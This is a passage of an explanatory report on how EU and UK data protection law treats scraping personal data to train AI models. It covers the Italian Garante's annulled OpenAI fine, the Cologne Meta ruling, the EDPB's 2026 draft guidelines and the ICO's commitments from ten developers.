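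On 11 April the Garante suspended the order on conditions that its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) lists. Several protected people who had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI had to tell them how it used their data for training and give them a way to object. It also had to let them correct false information about themselves, or have it deleted if correction was technically impossible. Another condition was a media campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably collected their personal data.

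OpenAI told the Garante that it relied on legitimate interests. It said that its training data came partly from the public internet, which it and other companies crawled, and that it left out sites containing large volumes of personal data.

The Garante adopted its final decision on 2 November 2024 and announced it on 20 December. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a further six-month information campaign. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". The fine also covered failures to report the March 2023 breach, inform people properly and check users' ages.

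In the decision itself, the Garante held more narrowly that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a lawful basis before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company did not finish the first draft of its legitimate interests assessment until 24 February 2023. The Garante left the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision, including this limited finding, on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had no power to issue it. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's authority, even if its processing affects people elsewhere. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so the Garante was entitled to open the case. But the Irish authority became OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before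 the Garante's final decision.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date. The Tribunale di Roma ruled that the case should have moved to Ireland because no authority had yet reached a final decision. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the law firm ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the remaining questions.

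The Italian case therefore sets no precedent on scraping for either side. At most, the annulled decision showed what the Garante expected a developer to document before launch.

### Cologne allows Meta to train on its users' posts

A German court considered the three-part test, but only in urgent proceedings. In April 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on users' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction, which the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused on 23 May (OLG Köln, *KI-Trainingsdatensatz*, 2025).

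Heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judges found Meta had a legitimate purpose and no less intrusive method that would be equally effective. Training required large amounts of data, which Meta could not reliably anonymise in full. The judges decided the balancing test in Meta's favour, noting that it had informed users the year before and that users could object. The ruling on the injunction is final, but the parties can still bring a full action.

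Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, regards the reasoning as an important reference for any company that wants to train AI on its users' or customers' data. A developer that scrapes other websites uses the data of people who are not its users or customers. It could make the same argument about necessity, since it also needs large amounts of text, but the argument about balancing is harder for it to make. Meta can notify its users through their accounts and connect an objection to the right person's posts, but a company that scrapes someone else's forum usually cannot do either.

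### Ireland advises companies before they launch

Meta had already changed its plans by the time the Cologne court ruled. It had originally wanted to start training about a year earlier. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), Meta then worked closely with the Irish authority and others, improved users' right to object and introduced technical measures to make people harder to identify. facultas (2025) reported that the Irish authority considered the revised plan lawful and intended to monitor the training without taking action against it.

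The Data Protection Commission described this kind of supervision in its September 2026 report, which covers 2021 to 2025. A unit for multinational technology companies discusses new products with them before the companies process any data or launch the products in Europe. Participation is voluntary, and the work is separate from formal inquiries. AI came up in significantly more of these discussions over the five years, partly because generative AI developed rapidly.

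Early advice is useful for scraping because a developer can drop a website from its collection list far more easily than it can alter a finished model. But a company's willingness to talk to its regulator does not prove that it scrapes lawfully, and an informal discussion does not set a precedent that a court or another developer can use.

Critics also doubt how firmly Ireland enforces the law when advice fails. The privacy group noyb, quoted in PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), said the Irish authority had collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines on large technology companies. Billions of euros in fines were still under appeal, so the figure partly reflects slow courts. After the Rome judgment, the Irish authority would have to decide whether OpenAI could rely on legitimate interests when it trained ChatGPT on scraped pages.

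## 2026: draft EU guidelines on scraping and commitments from developers in the UK

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 03/2026, adopted on 7 July 2026, propose a way to handle health details and other special category data, which its 2024 opinion had not dealt with. Almost any large scrape picks up such data. The draft also gives more specific advice than the opinion on whom a developer must inform and which sites it should avoid. The EDPB took comments until 30 October, and in mid-November its consultation page still offered only the first version.

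The draft covers private companies that train generative AI on data from other people's websites, whether they scrape it themselves, hire someone to do it or obtain a ready-made dataset. It doesn't cover a company that trains on its own users' posts, as Meta did in the Cologne case, or a broker that scrapes only to supply others.

### Who answers for a scraped dataset

If a developer pays a contractor to scrape a dataset and gives it documented instructions about sources and types of data, the EDPB generally regards the developer as the controller, and so as responsible for the scraping. The contractor may then be only a processor, an organisation that handles data on another's behalf.

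Two companies can also be joint controllers. In the EDPB's example, they decide together to develop a model and agree on the collection criteria, then one scrapes the data and the other trains the model. Both are responsible for the whole project, unlike a developer that only reuses a dataset someone else scraped.

CommonPool does not fit exactly into any of these categories. A company that runs CommonPool's download script scrapes the pictures again, so it would presumably be responsible for that scraping as well as for the training.

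### When a developer need not write to everyone

The GDPR requires a controller that gets personal data from a source other than the people concerned to inform them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns commercial developers not to rely on this exception routinely. Developers must weigh the effort of informing people against how not knowing would affect them. They assess this for the dataset as a whole, considering how many people are in it, how old the data are and what safeguards apply.

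The EDPB gives two contrasting examples. In one, a developer collects social media and forum pages going back 20 years, without direct identifiers such as names. The pages may concern millions of people whom the developer cannot contact, so it is allowed to publish a notice on its website instead. It also takes protective measures, such as leaving out pages where people are directly identifiable.

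In the other example, a developer wants to fine-tune a language model on two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people. The developer has their full names, email addresses and participant numbers, so it must inform each of them individually.

This seems to favour developers that collect more data and know less about whose it is. But the first example assumes that the data contain no direct identifiers, and few untargeted scrapes would meet that condition. The résumés in CommonPool, for example, presumably often include an email address.

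A public notice has to name the sources and describe the crawler, the software that collected the pages. If listing every source would take disproportionate effort, the developer should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out and explain why. The EDPB also recommends a searchable list of the scraped web addresses, with the dates of collection. A blogger who knew which developers to check could then find out whether they had taken her posts.

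She might still have trouble getting them deleted. A developer that doesn't need to know who people are has no duty to identify them just to answer their requests, so she would have to supply enough information for the developer to find her data.

### What robots.txt, CAPTCHAs and logins change

Website operators can signal that they don't want their sites scraped by using a robots.txt file, a similar file called ai.txt, or a CAPTCHA, a test that only a human is supposed to pass. The EDPB considers these signals in two parts of its analysis.

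The EDPB says that data minimisation, the GDPR principle that a controller may collect only the personal data it needs, does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. But it says that before collecting anything, a developer should define precise criteria and filter out unnecessary categories such as bank transactions and locations. The developer should also exclude sites used mainly by minors and sites that clearly oppose scraping.

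In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among the mitigating measures. If minimisation already requires a developer to respect the file, doing so can no longer count as an extra safeguard. The draft is not entirely clear on this point, because the main text says developers "should" exclude such sites, while the summary says they "could".

The signals also affect what people can reasonably expect. The EDPB says users can expect AI developers to collect their material if a platform is open and warns them about scraping, but not if it blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI development with users' data.

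In both of these examples the platform tells its users its position on scraping. Cases are harder when users have never heard of a site's robots.txt file. The EDPB says scraping is less foreseeable if people are aware of the restrictions, so a file they haven't noticed may have little effect on foreseeability, although it still matters for minimisation. The absence of a file does not amount to consent.

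Robots.txt is a technical convention, and the EDPB does not treat it as law. Ignoring the file to copy a table of rainfall figures does not breach the GDPR, because the table contains no personal data. But if the page contains people's names, ignoring the file makes it harder for the developer to show that it collected only what it needed and that people could have expected the scraping.

For pages behind a login, the EDPB suggests excluding personal data as a mitigating measure. It suggests the same for some open pages, where people probably do not realise how much a scraper can see. For example, a social network might send a scraper timestamps and access statistics that ordinary visitors never receive. Another example is an online register where anyone can look up a person's name and address. The register example is hard to reconcile with the EDPB's advice on accuracy, which recommends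 official sources such as government registries.

### A voice generator and a text model

A developer must state its interest clearly before it reaches the balancing test. This is difficult for the maker of a general-purpose model, who may not yet know how customers will use it. The EDPB recommends that such a developer describe the objective behind the model, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use. This is more lenient than requiring the developer to name every future use.

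Two of the EDPB's examples show how much then depends on safeguards. In the first, an organisation collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. Because it takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or limit malicious reuse, it cannot rely on legitimate interests.

In the second, the developer of a text model uses only freely accessible pages whose content people have manifestly made public themselves. It limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, names its sources in a public privacy policy and helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them. It uses copyright-protected material only if the rights holders have not objected to text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The EDPB concludes that the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

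A voice can identify a person and be used to impersonate them, but the example does not show that every voice generator would fail, because the organisation in it had taken no additional measures. A company that vetted its customers and blocked imitations of real people would have a better case, though the EDPB does not say whether that would be enough.

The text example is also limited, because it excludes what people post about each other. The gardener's blog would not qualify in full, since her brother did not publish his own diagnosis. A developer that scrapes a large part of the web cannot claim to match this example and has to make its own case under the balancing test.

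### A search-engine ruling as a way round Article 9

In *Mind the gap*, an article comparing the British and European positions, Jameson points out that none of the Article 9 exceptions for special category data applies neatly to developing a model.

Filtering reduces the problem but cannot remove it. Suppose a collection of web pages contains 10 million mentions of identifiable people's illnesses. A filter that catches 99 per cent of them misses 100,000, and one that catches 99.9 per cent still misses 10,000. Filters also flag harmless text by mistake. If the collection includes 5 billion harmless passages and the filter flags 1 per cent of them, the developer loses 50 million passages that it could lawfully have used.

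Read literally, Article 9 forbids keeping even the last 10,000 mentions. To avoid this result, the EDPB relies on *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on search engines. A search engine indexes pages about people's health or politics without first checking what they contain. The court held that the ban applies to a search engine's operator, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The operator has to check a page when a person complains that it appears in search results for their name.

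In 2024 the Dutch authority had considered whether scrapers might one day benefit from similar reasoning, and had decided not to count on it. The EDPB now thinks that they might, case by case, if the developer can show that four conditions are met:

- Its processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
- It has no intention of processing special category data, and collects only an incidental remainder despite trying not to.
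- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the data include such information, and therefore to prevent its collection.
- It takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to stop the information from spreading.

The fourth condition requires work throughout the life of the model. Before scraping, the developer must set precise criteria, filter out special category data and exclude sites that typically contain it. After scraping, the developer must immediately delete any such data it finds. It must also delete data when someone asks and gives a plausible indication that the data falls under Article 9.

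During development it has to prevent people from extracting such data from the model, test the model's resistance to privacy attacks and add output filters. Once the model is in use, its operator must constantly monitor the output. If a person's diagnosis appears in an answer, the operator must act at once, for instance by tightening the filter or blocking certain prompts.

Suppose that, on the forum about valve radios, a friend of the member with Parkinson's mentions his illness in a thread about soldering. The company did not want this information and would delete it on discovery, so it seems to meet the second condition. But a single forum may be small enough to check properly, and then the company would fail the third condition. A developer copying billions of pages could meet that condition more easily. Privacy advocates could reasonably object that this rewards a company for collecting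 more than it can inspect. The EDPB partly answers this in the necessity test, where it says that narrowing the collection may be crucial. It also insists that the ruling creates no general exemption, and that the scraping is unlawful if nothing in EU data protection law justifies the leftover data.

The comparison with search engines is the weakest part of the proposal. Operators of search engines and scrapers both copy pages automatically without knowing what is on them. But the ICO rejected the comparison in 2024, partly because removing data is much harder for a model's developer than for a search engine, and the EDPB accepts that difficulty. The EDPB also doesn't specify which similarities are enough to justify the comparison.

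The EDPB relies on output filters to make up for the difference, although these may not protect a model that anyone can download. It also mentions machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, as a possible alternative to filters or retraining if they can one day guarantee deletion.

Developers have the opposite complaint, that nobody can promise to prevent all extraction. The EDPB partly addresses this by asking for measures in line with the current state of the art, which developers must keep up to date. An authority must still decide how much extraction is compatible with a duty to "prevent" it. Only the Court of Justice can settle whether its reasoning about search engines applies to AI training.

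The European Commission had proposed a different solution in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It wanted the GDPR to state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, still subject to the balancing test. It also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for special category data that remain in AI training sets or models despite efforts to avoid them. Developers who found such data would have to remove them or, if that took disproportionate effort, keep them out of the model's output. These changes needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. The EDPB's draft interprets the existing GDPR and does not discuss the proposed changes.

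### What ten developers promised the ICO

The ICO approached the same problems by negotiating with individual companies. In 2025 it set up a programme to supervise developers of foundation models, large models that companies adapt for many products. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO chose 11 developers by considering how likely each was to break the rules, how much of the UK market it held and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. The ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) shows that in March it was still gathering evidence and seeking assurances from them.

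On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten of the eleven developers had changed their practices or committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its work with the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into Grok, the company's chatbot. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the investigation concerns the use of personal data and Grok's potential to generate harmful sexualised images and videos.

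The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards, according to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026). Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives two examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain why it processes their data at each stage of developing a model. Apple said its privacy documents and legitimate interests assessment would give more detail on the purposes of its training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude data.

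These improvements help anyone trying to judge a developer's reasoning, but a better explanation of a legitimate interests assessment does not show that the assessment is correct. Neither example would let a blogger check whether her own pages were in the training data, though the searchable list recommended by the EDPB could.

Poireault reports that the ICO expects developers who train models on personal data to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, enable people to exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. The last expectation addresses the lack of verifiable evidence about safeguards in the ICO's 2024 consultation.

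Jameson finds that the British and European positions broadly agree, but differ in practical detail, in the documents they require and in how they treat special category data. The ICO had previously held that Article 9 applies whether or not a controller intends to process such data. On that view, the 100,000 mentions of illness that the filter missed would need an exception even if the developer had tried hard to avoid them. The EDPB would allow the developer to argue that the ban applies only within the limits of the developer's responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

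The ICO also acknowledged that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law. It has raised the problem with the government because it thinks industry, regulators and ministers will have to solve it together. One open question is how someone can get their details removed from a model already trained on them (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). The ICO is also concerned about growing evidence that people can extract training data from models. Scraped pages may contain passwords and API keys (codes that programs use to access a service), and an attacker who extracts them could break into other systems.

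For now, the ICO has chosen to supervise companies that cooperate, even though it accepts that their usual way of training models is hard to reconcile with the law. It is monitoring whether the ten developers keep their commitments and says it will intervene if companies expose people to avoidable harm or go ahead without adequate safeguards.
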